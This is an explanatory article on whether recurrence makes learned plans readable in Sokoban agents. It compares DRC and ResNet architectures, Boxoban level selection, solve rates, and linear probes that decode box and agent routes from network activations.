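# Recurrent and feedforward Sokoban agents: is recurrence what makes a learned plan readable and steerable?

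## Sokoban, and what it means to read a plan from a network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes around a walled floor until every box stands on a marked square. Hiroyuki Imabayashi created it in 1981, and the name is Japanese for "warehouse keeper". AI researchers use it to test planning because a player who does not look ahead soon makes a mistake that no later move can undo.

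Neural networks can learn to play Sokoban well by trial and error. Some of them hold a plan in their internal activity, from which a linear classifier can read the routes the boxes will take, often dozens of moves in advance. The two main studies are *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). Both focus on the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network, meaning it carries a memory from each move to the next. Each study examines a residual network (ResNet), a feedforward design that computes everything afresh from the current board, only in an appendix. There is therefore little evidence on whether recurrence is what makes a learned plan readable or is incidental.

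### The rules, and a level with a trap in it

The board is a grid of walls and floor, and some floor squares are targets. At each turn the player moves one square up, down, left or right. The player can push a box by walking into it but cannot pull one. The box moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves.

Most of the difficulty comes from that last rule. To move a box left, the player has to stand on its right, so a box in a corner can never be moved, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. The game doesn't end or give any sign when a push makes the level unsolvable. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, as Bush and colleagues note, so no known general method for solving it stays fast as the boards grow.

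Here is a small level with two boxes. `#` marks a wall, `@` the player, `$` a box, and `.` a target.

```
#########
#   #####
#   #####
# @$. $.#
#   #####
#########
```

Pushing the left-hand box one square right, onto the adjacent target, makes the level unsolvable. That target is at the mouth of a corridor one square wide, and the second box is further in. The player needs to get behind the second box to push it onto the far target, but the first box would block the way. Pushing the first box further would only move it down the corridor until it met the second, and the player cannot push two boxes at once.

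The solution leaves the near target until last. The player walks round below the first box, pushes it up one square, goes through the gap into the corridor and pushes the second box home. Then it comes back out, circles round above the first box, pushes it down to where it started, and finally pushes it right onto the near target. That takes seventeen moves, four of them pushes. (Even the sidestep can go wrong: pushing the first box down instead of up jams it in a corner.)

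Bush and colleagues built 200 test levels on this pattern, from 25 designs and their rotations and reflections. Their DRC agent solved none of them when it acted immediately, but solved the vast majority when the experimenters first held it still for some steps.

### Boxoban

Both groups trained their agents on levels from Boxoban, a large collection of computer-generated puzzles that DeepMind released (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2018, *boxoban levels*). Each board is 10×10 squares, including a surrounding wall that leaves an 8×8 playable area, and has four boxes and four targets.

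The collection has three grades, and how the team made them matters for any comparison between networks. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, the paper that introduced the DRC. The unfiltered set, with 900,000 training levels, comes straight from the generator. For the medium set, they trained a small DRC whose memory they wiped at every step, gave it newly generated levels, and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts. This yielded 450,000 levels for training and 50,000 for evaluation. For the hard set, they trained a larger DRC with its memory intact until it solved about 85% of a mixture of easy and medium levels. From a separate batch of medium levels, they kept the first 3,332 that this agent failed ten times.

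So levels are labelled "medium" or "hard" because particular networks failed to solve them. For medium levels, that network was an agent with no memory between moves. A ResNet also has no memory between moves, though it is much deeper, so some of its trouble with medium levels may come from how those levels were selected. It is hard to say how much, since nobody seems to have filtered a set of levels by a ResNet's failures instead.

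The agent learns from a score. In the version Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.1 points for every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level. At evaluation, an episode ends after 120 steps if the agent has not finished. In the small level above, the greedy first push gains a point immediately, but an agent that makes it and then wanders until the episode ends scores −11. The seventeen-move solution scores 10.3.

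The two other papers list a step penalty of 0.01, ten times smaller. The scores that Taufeeque and colleagues report fit the larger figure. A solved four-box level is worth 14 points before the step penalty, and their best agent averages about 10.5 on the easy test levels, which leaves room for about 35 moves at 0.1 each. The difference matters because the step penalty determines how much reward an agent loses by delaying.

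### Planning without a model

All these agents learn by model-free reinforcement learning. The network receives the board and puts out two things, a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of the score still to come (the value). Training pushes up the probability of moves that turned out better than the estimate and pushes down the rest. In symbols, the quantity to maximise is the return

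G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

where R_t is the reward at step t and γ, here 0.97, discounts rewards that lie further off. The update to the policy's weights θ follows the direction

(g_t − v_θ(h_t)) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

where h_t is the history of observations, a_t the move made, π_θ the policy, v_θ the value estimate and g_t an estimate of the return from the moves actually played. Nothing in the expression rewards the network for predicting the next board. Foresight can still pay. With this discount, the 10 points for finishing the small level on the seventeenth move count for about 6 at the outset, far more than the single point for the greedy push.

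A model-based agent, by contrast, has a model of the game, either given in advance, as in DeepMind's AlphaZero, or learned, as in its successor MuZero, and it searches that model to see where its moves would lead. Many textbook definitions reserve "planning" for this kind of explicit look-ahead. By such a definition, a model-free agent cannot plan, however well it plays, and good play in Sokoban would have to come from many learned rules of thumb. But training might have produced a planning procedure inside the network even though nobody designed one. Guez and colleagues ask, as a thought experiment, whether it would make sense to deny that a deep network plans if it had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

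They judged planning by behaviour, naming three properties that an agent able to plan should show and testing the DRC for each.

An agent that plans should generalise to situations it has not met. Agents trained on levels with four boxes were tested on levels with up to seven. The performance of DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs the whole stack three times per move, fell by 3.5%. The performance of DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, fell by 18.5%.

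It should learn from little data. When the training set shrank from 900,000 levels to 10,000, the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones was 6.5% for the larger network and 33.5% for the smaller.

An agent that plans should also benefit from extra time to think. Experimenters test this with *thinking steps*, in which the agent receives the same board again and its chosen move is not carried out. Up to ten of these at the start of an episode raised the DRCs' success on medium levels by about 5%. A recurrent network whose memory had no spatial layout showed no such gain. Taufeeque and colleagues later described a medium level that illustrates the effect. Without thinking steps, their DRC(3,3) pushed one box a square to the right and then, while trying to deliver a second box, blocked a third from its target. After six thinking steps, it delivered the second box first and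 solved the level.

Of these tests, extra thinking time is the most informative about the DRC but the least useful for comparing it with a ResNet. A ResNet has no memory, so it repeats the same computation whenever it sees the same board and cannot benefit from extra steps. Guez and colleagues acknowledged that a deep feedforward network could in principle run an iterative procedure across its layers within a single move, which this test would not detect. Finding out whether a ResNet has a plan therefore requires examining its internals.

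### Plan, causally represented plan, search

Looking inside requires a definition of what to look for. Taufeeque and colleagues start from a very weak one: a *plan* is a sequence of future actions. Anything that acts will have one of those. The work is done by their second definition, that of a *causally represented* plan. Let z_t be the network's activations now, s_k a hypothetical state of the game at some later time k, and m a simple model such as a logistic regression. The network causally represents its plan if two things hold:

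1. The model recovers the later action from the present activations with sufficient accuracy, a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) on average.
2. Modifying z_t alters what the agent does in the way that m predicts, so that the same relation still holds afterwards.

The term s_k explains how a picture of arrows can count as a sequence of actions. The most informative probes in both studies label every square of the board with the direction in which a box will next leave it, or with "never" if no box will. Given a state of the game, the label under a box gives the next push. For the solution to the small level above, the correct labels at the start are "up" on the first box's square, "down" on the square above it, "right" on the second box's square, and "never" everywhere else. The losing plan differs in only two labels, with "right" under the first box and "never" on the square above it.

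Such a map also doesn't record the order in which the agent will deal with the boxes. It shows only the next push from each square, so the first box's final push to the right appears only after the push upward has happened. Bush and colleagues checked whether their DRC also stores an ordered list, with a separate entry for each of the next ten moves. Linear probes for those entries were not much better than probes on the raw board, so the DRC seems to store its plan in the map.

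Taufeeque and colleagues say a network *searches* if it generates several candidate plans, whole or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. This is a stronger claim than saying the network has a causally represented plan, which it could have without searching.

Bush and colleagues define planning differently. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. Forming plans and being guided by them correspond fairly closely to a causally represented plan. The two accounts differ on evaluation, which Bush and colleagues treat as part of planning and the other group treats as part of search only.

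The two groups interpret similar observations differently. Both saw the DRC's map show a box going one way and, a little later, another. Bush and colleagues think this suggests that the agent evaluated a naive route and judged it inadequate, and they liken the whole process to a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for further signs of search, such as two plans present at once or a separate value for each plan, and did not find them. They conclude, with self-described low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search in their sense, but they grant that most of their evidence would fit either search or the gradual repair of a single plan.

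The caution seems right, because a network that overwrote blocked routes without comparing alternatives could produce the same changing arrows. Bush and colleagues also present this part of their evidence as qualitative. The causally represented plan is the more useful notion for comparing a DRC with a ResNet anyway, because an experimenter can test both halves of it on any network, with or without memory.

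### Four questions about legibility

"Legible" can mean several things, and a network may be legible in one way and opaque in another.

If a simple probe can read the plan from the activations, that shows the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A separate test is whether an experimenter can change the plan and have the behaviour change to match. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which box their DRC would move next, and it did fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) of 74.2%. But edits made through that probe had the intended effect on the agent's actions in only 5.5% of cases. Their appendix on the ResNet reports probes but no edits, so it only provides evidence about whether the plan can be read, even though they describe the ResNet's plan as causal too.

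Another question is whether the plan improves with more computation. In a DRC it could improve over repeated passes within a move or from one move to the next, but in a ResNet it could improve only from layer to layer, and the network does not carry the result over to the next move.

The hardest question is whether anyone can explain, from the weights, how the network builds the plan. A probe finds the arrows but doesn't show how the network produced them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer for a recurrent Sokoban network. It traces the plan to particular channels of the network's memory, and finds that the convolutional weights between those channels encode the change of position that each move produces. Those weights extend a path square by square, forward from a box and backward from a target. Where a path meets an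 obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route.

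## The two kinds of network and how well they play

The DRC and the ResNet both turn a picture of the board into a move, mainly using convolutions. A convolution applies the same small filter at every square, so each square's new values depend on that square and those near it. Only the DRC carries these values over to the next move.

### One move through DRC(3,3)

The best-studied DRC is the DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque and colleagues trained at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley. Suppose it receives the small two-box level shown earlier, padded with wall to fill a 10×10 board. The input is an image with one pixel per square, coloured black for wall, brown for a box, pink for a target and green for the player. Each pixel has three colour values, so the input is 300 numbers.

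An encoder turns these into a grid with 32 numbers on every square. Each of the 32 is a *channel*, so channel 5 is one number per square across the whole board. The encoded board at move t is e_t. The encoder has two convolutional layers with 4×4 filters and nothing nonlinear between them, so together they are equivalent to one layer with 7×7 filters that computes weighted sums of the colours. Such a layer cannot pick out only the boxes that have a wall behind them, because that takes a nonlinear step, which has to happen later in the network.

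The encoded board goes to three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard recurrent unit that controls its memory with *gates*, numbers that set how much old content to keep, how much new content to write and how much of the result to pass on. In a ConvLSTM the memory is a grid in the shape of the board. Each layer has two such grids, a cell state c and an output h, with 32 channels each. At layer d and tick n, the layer computes

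```
f = σ( W_fe ∗ e_t + W_f1 ∗ h[d−1, n] + W_f2 ∗ h[d, n−1] + b_f )      forget gate
i = σ( W_ie ∗ e_t + W_i1 ∗ h[d−1, n] + W_i2 ∗ h[d, n−1] + b_i )      input gate
o = σ( W_oe ∗ e_t + W_o1 ∗ h[d−1, n] + W_o2 ∗ h[d, n−1] + b_o )      output gate
j = tanh( W_je ∗ e_t + W_j1 ∗ h[d−1, n] + W_j2 ∗ h[d, n−1] + b_j )   new content

c[d, n] = f ⊙ c[d, n−1] + i ⊙ j
h[d, n] = o ⊙ tanh( c[d, n] )
```

The symbol ∗ stands for a convolution with a 3×3 filter, and ⊙ for multiplying two grids number by number. The function σ squeezes its input into the range 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into −1 to 1. Training sets separate weights W and b for each layer. Guez and colleagues gave these equations for the original DRC. FAR.AI's version uses tanh for the output gate too, so o can flip the sign of what the layer passes on.

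The line for c gives the network a memory. On a square where f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the cell state stays as it was, so the network does not have to work out again at the next tick what it recorded there. Where f is close to 0, the old content disappears and j can take its place.

Every gate depends on the encoded board, the layer's own previous output, and h[d−1, n], the output that the layer below has just produced. Layer 1 has no layer below it, so it receives layer 3's output from the previous tick instead. This *top-down skip connection* lets layer 1 build on layer 3's earlier results.

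The equations leave out two inputs, which enter the gates in the same way as the others. One is a fixed map with ones along the edge of the board and zeros inside, which lets the filters detect where the board ends. The other comes from a step called *pool-and-inject*. For each channel of the layer's previous output, the network takes the mean and the maximum over the whole board, mixes the two with learned weights, and copies the result onto every square. A 3×3 filter moves information only one square at a time, but a pooled value reaches the far corner in a single tick. However, a high maximum shows only that some pattern is present on the board, not where it is. When Guez and colleagues removed pool-and-inject, their DRC learned more slowly at first but ended up equally good.

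One pass through all three layers is a tick. Let s stand for the six grids together (c and h for each layer, 19,200 numbers in all) and f_θ for one tick. The state from which the network chooses its move at step t is then

s_t = f_θ(f_θ(… f_θ(s_{t−1}, e_t) …, e_t), e_t)

with N applications of f_θ, which makes three for DRC(3,3). Here s is the memory of the network and not the state of the game, and f_θ is the whole tick and not the forget gate. The weights θ stay the same from tick to tick, as does the encoded board, and only the state changes. At the next move, the network starts from s_t with a newly encoded board.

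After the third tick, the network flattens the output of layer 3 into a list of 3,200 numbers and feeds it to 256 hidden units with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. One linear layer uses the outputs of these units to compute a score for each of the four moves, which gives the policy, and another uses them to compute the value.

Most of the network's weights are in this last stage. Connecting 3,200 numbers to 256 units takes 819,456 of the DRC(3,3)'s 1,285,125 parameters. The encoder has about 18,000. The three recurrent layers, which are the part of the network that can carry a plan from move to move, have only about 446,000 in total.

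Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), which differs in some ways from FAR.AI's. Its input is symbolic, whereas FAR.AI's network receives a picture. Each square of the 8×8 playable area is represented by seven numbers, six zeros and a one, and the position of the one shows whether the square holds wall, floor, a box, the player and so on. The encoder has 3×3 filters, and the encoded board also goes directly to the final stage, alongside the output of layer 3. The agent can also stay put, a fifth action that FAR.AI's agent lacks.

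### The two ResNets

The two groups' ResNets share little beyond skip connections and a lack of memory, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

FAR.AI's ResNet has nine blocks and follows a design by Guez and colleagues. The image goes straight into the first block, with no separate encoder. A block starts with a convolution and then makes two corrections to the result. Leaving out the constant terms,

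u₀ = W₀ ∗ x

u₁ = u₀ + W₁ ∗ relu(u₀)

u₂ = u₁ + W₂ ∗ relu(u₁)

where x is the block's input and u₂ its output. The additions are the skip connections. Because of them, each convolution after the first adds something to the existing values and does not have to replace them. All the filters are 4×4. The first two blocks have 32 channels and the other seven have 64, always at the full 10×10 resolution. The final stage has the same form as the DRC's, except that it starts from 6,400 numbers.

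The ResNet of Bush and colleagues has 24 simpler blocks. Each computes

relu(x + LN(W₂ ∗ relu(LN(W₁ ∗ x))))

where LN is layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard mean and spread. Every block has 32 channels, as many as each layer of their DRC, and the input is the same symbolic board.

In the notation used for the DRC, either ResNet is a chain of K blocks that runs once on the current board x_t:

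z_t = B_K(B_{K−1}(… B_1(x_t) …)), with K = 9 or K = 24.

Each block B has its own weights, whereas the DRC applies the same f_θ repeatedly. No term on the right-hand side comes from move t−1.

| | DRC(3,3), FAR.AI | 9-block ResNet, FAR.AI | DRC(3,3), symbolic input | 24-block ResNet, symbolic input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10×10 image | 10×10 image | 8×8 squares, 7 numbers each | 8×8 squares, 7 numbers each |
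| Layers in sequence per move | 9 ConvLSTM layers | 27 convolutions | 9 ConvLSTM layers | 48 convolutions |
| Channels | 32 | 32, then 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Training steps | 2 billion | 2 billion | 250 million | 250 million |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 99.3% | 97.9% | 97.3% | not reported |

The last row has no solve rate because Bush and colleagues describe the internals of their ResNet but don't report how often it solves levels. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper how well that network plays. Their DRC's solve rate of 97.3% is about what we would expect after 250 million steps, since FAR.AI's DRC solved 95.4% after 100 million and 97.9% after 500 million.

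Some of the network sizes printed in Guez and colleagues' 2019 paper are wrong. It listed 52.6 million parameters for the Sokoban ResNet and 2.04 million for DRC(3,3), which suggested that a recurrent network had beaten a feedforward one 26 times its size. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 3,068,421 parameters in their own ResNet, about 2.4 times as many as in their DRC. The DeepMind team confirmed to them that the original networks were of comparable size and that some of the printed figures were typographical errors. The layer sizes in the 2019 paper also add up to roughly 3 million parameters for the ResNet. More than half of the parameters in FAR.AI's ResNet are again in the final stage. Without that stage, the ResNet has about 1.43 million weights and the DRC 0.46 million.

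All four networks were trained with IMPALA, a method in which many copies of the agent play at once while a central learner updates the weights. Because the copies play with slightly outdated weights, IMPALA applies a correction called V-trace. At FAR.AI, 256 copies each played 20 moves per update on the unfiltered training levels. Training ended after 2,002,944,000 moves, about 3 million more than the intended 2 billion, because of a rounding error. The learning rate fell linearly to a hundredth of its starting value.

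FAR.AI tuned the training settings on both the ResNet and DRC(3,3), then used one set for every network. This makes the comparison stronger than if the settings had been tuned on only one of the two. The team trained five copies of each design from different random seeds and picked one of each to examine closely.

### Counting the steps of computation

If a network extends a route square by square, each extension builds on the previous one, so the number of layers that run in sequence limits how far the network can extend the route, regardless of their width.

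On a single move, DRC(3,3) runs three ConvLSTM layers three times, for 9 layers in sequence. The 9-block ResNet runs 27 convolutions and the 24-block ResNet runs 48, so the feedforward networks are deeper within one move. The comparison is rough, because a ConvLSTM layer also multiplies its gates together and does more than a plain convolution, but it is enough to show that the ResNets are not shallow next to the DRC.

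The DRC keeps its state between moves, so its depth builds up over an episode. By the time it chooses its move at step t, it has applied 9t layers. FAR.AI's ResNet applies 27 layers to choose each move, then starts again with the new board. The DRC reaches 27 at the third move. The median solution of an unfiltered training level takes 30 moves, and by then the DRC has applied 270 layers, ten times as many as the ResNet can apply to one decision.

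Earlier layers help only if their results still apply. In Sokoban they mostly do, because one move shifts the player and at most one box, and the routes for the other boxes usually remain good. More generally, as Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) describe in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, computation can accumulate when consecutive steps belong to the same larger problem, as when an agent refines its plan while walking down a corridor. If every step posed a new problem that needed an immediate answer, a memory of earlier computation would be useless.

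Training can also shape what the DRC stores. Bush and colleagues, like DeepMind before them, trained their DRC on stretches of 20 moves, and the learning signal ran backwards through the whole stretch, up to 180 layer applications. If something the network stored at one move improved its choice fifteen moves later, training could strengthen the weights that stored it.

A ResNet carries no hidden state from one time step to the next. Guez and colleagues pointed out that deep ResNets are "incapable of caching implicit iterative planning steps over time steps", so if a route is only three-quarters finished when the last block runs, the network loses it.

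The ResNet's field of view covers the whole board, so limited reach cannot explain its trouble. A convolutional network with small filters and few layers can fail because information from one end of the board never reaches the other, but the ResNet has enough layers to avoid this. Each 4×4 filter reaches one square further on one side and two on the other, so stacking 27 of them gives a field of view of 1 + 27 × 3 = 82 squares, on a board ten squares wide. Even in the slower direction, information moves one square with every convolution, and the opposite edge is at most nine squares away. By the end of the third block, after nine convolutions, the values on any square can therefore depend on every other square, and six more blocks follow.

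The same holds for the 24-block ResNet. Bush and colleagues do not give its filter size, but if it uses 3×3 filters like those in their DRC, seven of its 48 convolutions are enough to cross an 8×8 board. Whatever the filter size, the final stage of each of these networks takes in the whole board.

Reach measures distance in a straight line, however, and boxes seldom travel in straight lines. At one square per layer, a winding route of 20 squares takes 20 layers to lay out, or about 10 if the network works from the box and the target at once. The network could handle all four boxes in parallel. By this estimate, 27 convolutions are enough to lay out most routes on an 8×8 area once, but they leave less room for finding that a route is blocked, erasing part of it and trying another. This estimate is based on the architecture, not on measurements, and a trained ResNet may use its layers quite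 differently.

FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) uses about 136 million multiplications per move and the 9-block ResNet about 144 million, going by the published layer sizes. The DRC has far fewer weights in its layers but uses each of them three times per move. FAR.AI's comparison therefore holds computation per move nearly constant, although the DRC also has the results of its computation on earlier moves.

### How many levels they solve

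The percentages below are for the two networks that Taufeeque and colleagues chose to study closely, at four points in training. The unfiltered column uses 1,000 test levels, and the medium column uses the medium set's evaluation levels, which neither network trained on.

| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
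| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

The results at 1 billion steps are close to those of Guez and colleagues, who reported that their ResNet solved 96% of unfiltered levels and DRC(3,3) solved 99% after the same amount of training. The gap between their networks was much larger after 20 million steps, when the DRC solved 80% of levels and the ResNet 14%. FAR.AI's team found the original results hard to reproduce. Their learning curves for both designs ended up compatible with DeepMind's, but fluctuated more during training and varied more between seeds.

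The DRC is better in every row. At the end of training, it fails on 7 in 1,000 unfiltered levels, while the ResNet fails on 21. On medium levels, the DRC's lead narrows with every row, from 29 percentage points after 100 million steps to 17 at the end, and the ResNet was still improving faster than the DRC in the second billion steps. Whether the ResNet would have caught up is unknown. The learning rate was almost zero by the end, so neither network could have improved much further in this experiment.

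The average scores suggest that the two networks take about the same number of steps on the levels they solve. At the end of training, the DRC averages 4.52 points on medium levels and the ResNet 1.16. A failed level scores roughly 20 points lower than a solved one, because the agent misses the finishing bonus and at least one box's point, and loses 0.1 points for each of some 80 further steps. The ResNet fails 17 more levels in every 100 than the DRC, which lowers its average by about 3.4 points and accounts for the entire difference.

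Taufeeque and colleagues plotted success on easy levels against success on harder ones for many checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training. ResNets and DRCs with comparable results on the easy set also performed similarly on the harder sets. The one slight exception was a recurrent network, the small DRC(1,1). Although the comparison did not test foresight directly, it suggests that the ResNet's result in the medium column does not reflect a particular weakness on levels that demand it.

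Two pairs of networks in the table have equal scores on unfiltered levels, so they show how closely the two kinds agree on medium levels. The ResNet after 1 billion steps and the DRC after 100 million both solve 95.4% of unfiltered levels, and they solve 50.0% and 47.9% of medium levels. The ResNet after 2 billion steps and the DRC after 500 million both solve 97.9% of unfiltered levels, and they solve 59.4% and 66.6% of medium levels. The DRC's 7-point lead in the second pair might be the start of a real difference among strong players. It might also be chance, because each figure comes from one network, and a score of 97.9% on 1,000 levels has a standard error of nearly half a point.

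For most of its training, the ResNet resembles a DRC at an earlier stage. It needs ten times as many steps to reach a solve rate of 95.4% and four times as many to reach 97.9%, but at those rates it does not seem especially weak on hard levels. This weakens the common inference that the DRC's higher solve rate shows the value of planning. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, FAR.AI's summary of the first version of the study, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) took the DRC's advantage over a ResNet with more than twice its parameters as further evidence of how useful planning is. The inference would hold if the ResNet did not plan, but the revised paper reports a long-term plan in the ResNet too. The revised paper concludes from the ResNet's lower solve rates that the DRC builds better plans. That may be true, but the ResNet would also solve fewer levels if it had learned less from the same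 number of moves, and the solve rates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Guez and colleagues exceeded these figures for medium levels by training a DRC(3,3) directly on those levels. It solved 91.5% of them after 1 billion steps. They did not report the same experiment with a ResNet. That comparison would be useful, given how DeepMind selected the medium levels.

### Taking away only the memory

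FAR.AI's two networks differ in more than memory. The DRC also has gates, shares weights between ticks, pools over the whole board, and uses smaller filters and fewer channels, and any of these could contribute to its lead. Anokhin and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two versions of stacked ConvLSTM networks on four-box Sokoban, one that carries its state from move to move and one that does not, with otherwise identical architecture and training. Each network made a single pass through its layers per move, so memory between moves was the only form of recurrence.

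They also gave both versions about the same amount of computation per move and varied how the network spent it. A layer could contain several units side by side (the paper's term is *experts*), and each unit could be narrow or wide. The work per move is then approximately

W ≈ L · E · C(d)

where L is the number of layers in sequence, E the number of experts in each layer, and C(d) the cost of one expert of width d. With W fixed, a network with fewer layers can afford more or wider experts in each.

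On all three budgets tested, the agents with memory scored higher than those without, and they did best with two to four layers. On the smallest budget, the agents with memory did best with four layers and those without did best with eight, but the average score without memory was still much lower. On the largest budget, the agents without memory were still improving at 16 layers. The team then repeated the experiment with a plainer convolutional network that has no LSTM cell. The only architectural difference between its two versions was a connection that fed the final activations from the previous move into the first layer. The version with that connection again stopped gaining from extra layers sooner.

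These results fit the count of serial steps, because a network that can continue its earlier work needs fewer layers on each move. They are also better evidence that memory itself improves play than FAR.AI's comparison is. However, some configurations had only three random seeds, and the results are average scores, whereas the other studies report solve rates. The results also do not show how a ResNet of any particular depth would perform, because the version without memory was a modified ConvLSTM in one experiment and a different convolutional design in the other. But agents without memory kept improving well beyond the depth at which the recurrent ones stopped, so FAR.AI's nine-block ResNet may understate how well a feedforward network can play Sokoban.

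## Reading box and agent paths with linear probes

Solve rates measure how well a network plays, but not whether it works out its routes in advance. To find out, both groups tried to read those routes from the activations. They needed a record of where the boxes and the player eventually went, and a classifier too simple to work out the routes itself.

### Labelling the board after the game

The researchers record a trained agent's activations at every move of an episode. They can label the boards only after the episode ends, because the labels describe what the agent went on to do. For each recorded move, they label every square with the direction in which a box is next pushed off it, or "never" if no box is pushed off it later in the episode. A second set of labels describes the player's own path in the same way.

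The two papers define this second set differently. Bush and colleagues label a square with the direction of the agent's next move onto it, and Taufeeque and colleagues with the direction of the agent's next move off it. The maps below show all three kinds of label for the small two-box level, just before the first move of the seventeen-move solution. A dot means "never".

```
box, off      agent, onto   agent, off
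#########     #########     #########
#···#####     #·↑→#####     #·→↓#####
#··↓#####     #·↑↓#####     #·↑←#####
#··↑··→·#     #·←↑→→→·#     #·↓→→→←·#
#···#####     #·↓→#####     #·→↑#####
#########     #########     #########
```

The two agent maps have arrows on the same eleven squares, but the arrows match on only three. For example, the player moves up onto the first box's square, pushing the box away, and then leaves to the right, into the corridor.

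The "onto" label is closely tied to the box label, because the player pushes a box off a square by moving onto that square in the same direction. On all three squares with a box arrow, the "onto" map has the same arrow and the "off" map has a different one. Bush and colleagues also tried the "off" version on their DRC, and one-square probes read it moderately less well. So the task for the agent probe used by Taufeeque's group may have been somewhat harder.

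The labels change as the player and the boxes move, so each move of an episode supplies a freshly labelled board.

### The probe and its score

The probe is a linear classifier. If g is the list of activations at a square, the probe computes one number for each label k,

l_k = w_k · g

and chooses the label with the highest. Training adjusts the weights w_k until the correct label comes out highest as often as possible. The same weights serve every square, so the probe works only if the network marks "a box will leave here upwards" in the same way all over the board.

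Bush and colleagues gave their probes the cell state of one layer after the third tick. One kind of probe received the 32 numbers for a single square and had 160 weights, 32 for each of the five labels. A second kind received the 3×3 patch around the square and had 1,440 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes containing 106,600 moves, or about 6.8 million labelled squares, and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

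A one-square probe cannot trace a route, because it has no access to the neighbouring squares and can only compute a weighted sum of 32 numbers. If it correctly predicts that a box will turn left at a square five steps from now, the network must already have brought the relevant information to that square.

Accuracy would be a poor way to score such a probe. In the box map above, only three squares have arrows, so a probe that predicted "never" everywhere would be right on 61 of the 64 squares in an 8×8 area, or 95%. In ordinary levels, about 90% of the box labels and about 80% of the agent labels are "never", judging from the precision and recall figures that Bush's group published.

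The usual remedy is to score each label separately. For "up", precision is the share of squares marked "up" by the probe that really had that label, and recall is the share of real "up" squares that the probe found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. For boxes moving up, the one-square probe on layer 2 has a precision of 90.5% and a recall of 92.0%, which gives an F1 of 91.3%. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five labels. If 90% of squares are "never", a probe that always predicts "never" has an F1 of about 95% for that label and zero for the other four. Its macro F1 is therefore only 19%.

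### What the probes found in the DRC

The table gives macro F1 scores for the DRC(3,3), averaged here from the per-label scores that Bush and colleagues list. The first row is for probes that received only the symbolic board.

| Probe input | Boxes, one square | Boxes, 3×3 patch | Agent, one square | Agent, 3×3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 25.4% | 52.3% | 22.6% | 46.2% |
| Layer 1 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 80.2% | 88.5% |
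| Layer 2 | 93.5% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 88.9% |
| Layer 3 | 87.4% | 93.9% | 85.2% | 89.6% |

A probe on one square of the raw board receives only that square's contents, so at best it can predict the most common label for squares of that kind. The only direction it predicted was "right". A probe on one square of the DRC's activations does far better at every layer, and the paths can be decoded from all three layers at the end of the move.

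Bush and colleagues concluded that the DRC stores its plan square by square, because widening the probe's patch to 3×3 squares helped so little. If the network spread each arrow over several neighbouring squares, the wider patch should help a lot, as it does on the raw board, where it doubles the box score. Patches of 5×5 and 7×7 also helped the raw-board probes far more than the DRC probes.

This evidence is clearest for boxes in layer 2, where the patch adds only 1.2 points. In layer 1 it adds 6.9, which roughly halves the gap to a perfect score. The one-square scores for the outer layers also vary by direction. In layer 3, the F1 is 88% for boxes moving up but 81% for boxes moving left, whereas the 3×3 probe scores between 91% and 94% for every direction. Perhaps these layers store some of their arrows one square away from where they belong. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar displacement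 in their own DRC, where a layer 3 channel marks each target one square off. So "square by square" is a good description of the plan, but some of it may be slightly out of place.

The network could also have stored something simpler than direction, such as whether a box will ever leave a square. Bush and colleagues trained probes for these yes-or-no labels and found them only mildly easier to predict than the directions. If the network stored mainly which squares a route crosses, the direction probes should have done much worse than the yes-or-no probes.

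Box routes are easier to read than the agent's path. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded plans on the board, they found far fewer mistakes in the box arrows, and the mistakes in the agent's path were mostly in the walking between pushes. This may have more to do with Sokoban than with the network. In an open room, a player moving two squares up and two squares right has six equally short routes. The choice doesn't affect the solution, so the network gains little from choosing a route early.

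Taufeeque and colleagues set up their probes differently. They used the hard Boxoban levels, reasoning that greedy play cannot solve them. Each probe received the cell state and output of all three layers, or 192 numbers per square. They left out the first five moves of each episode because the plan was still forming. The F1 was 86.4% for boxes and 72.3% for the agent's path. A probe trained to predict which target would receive a box next scored only 54.3%.

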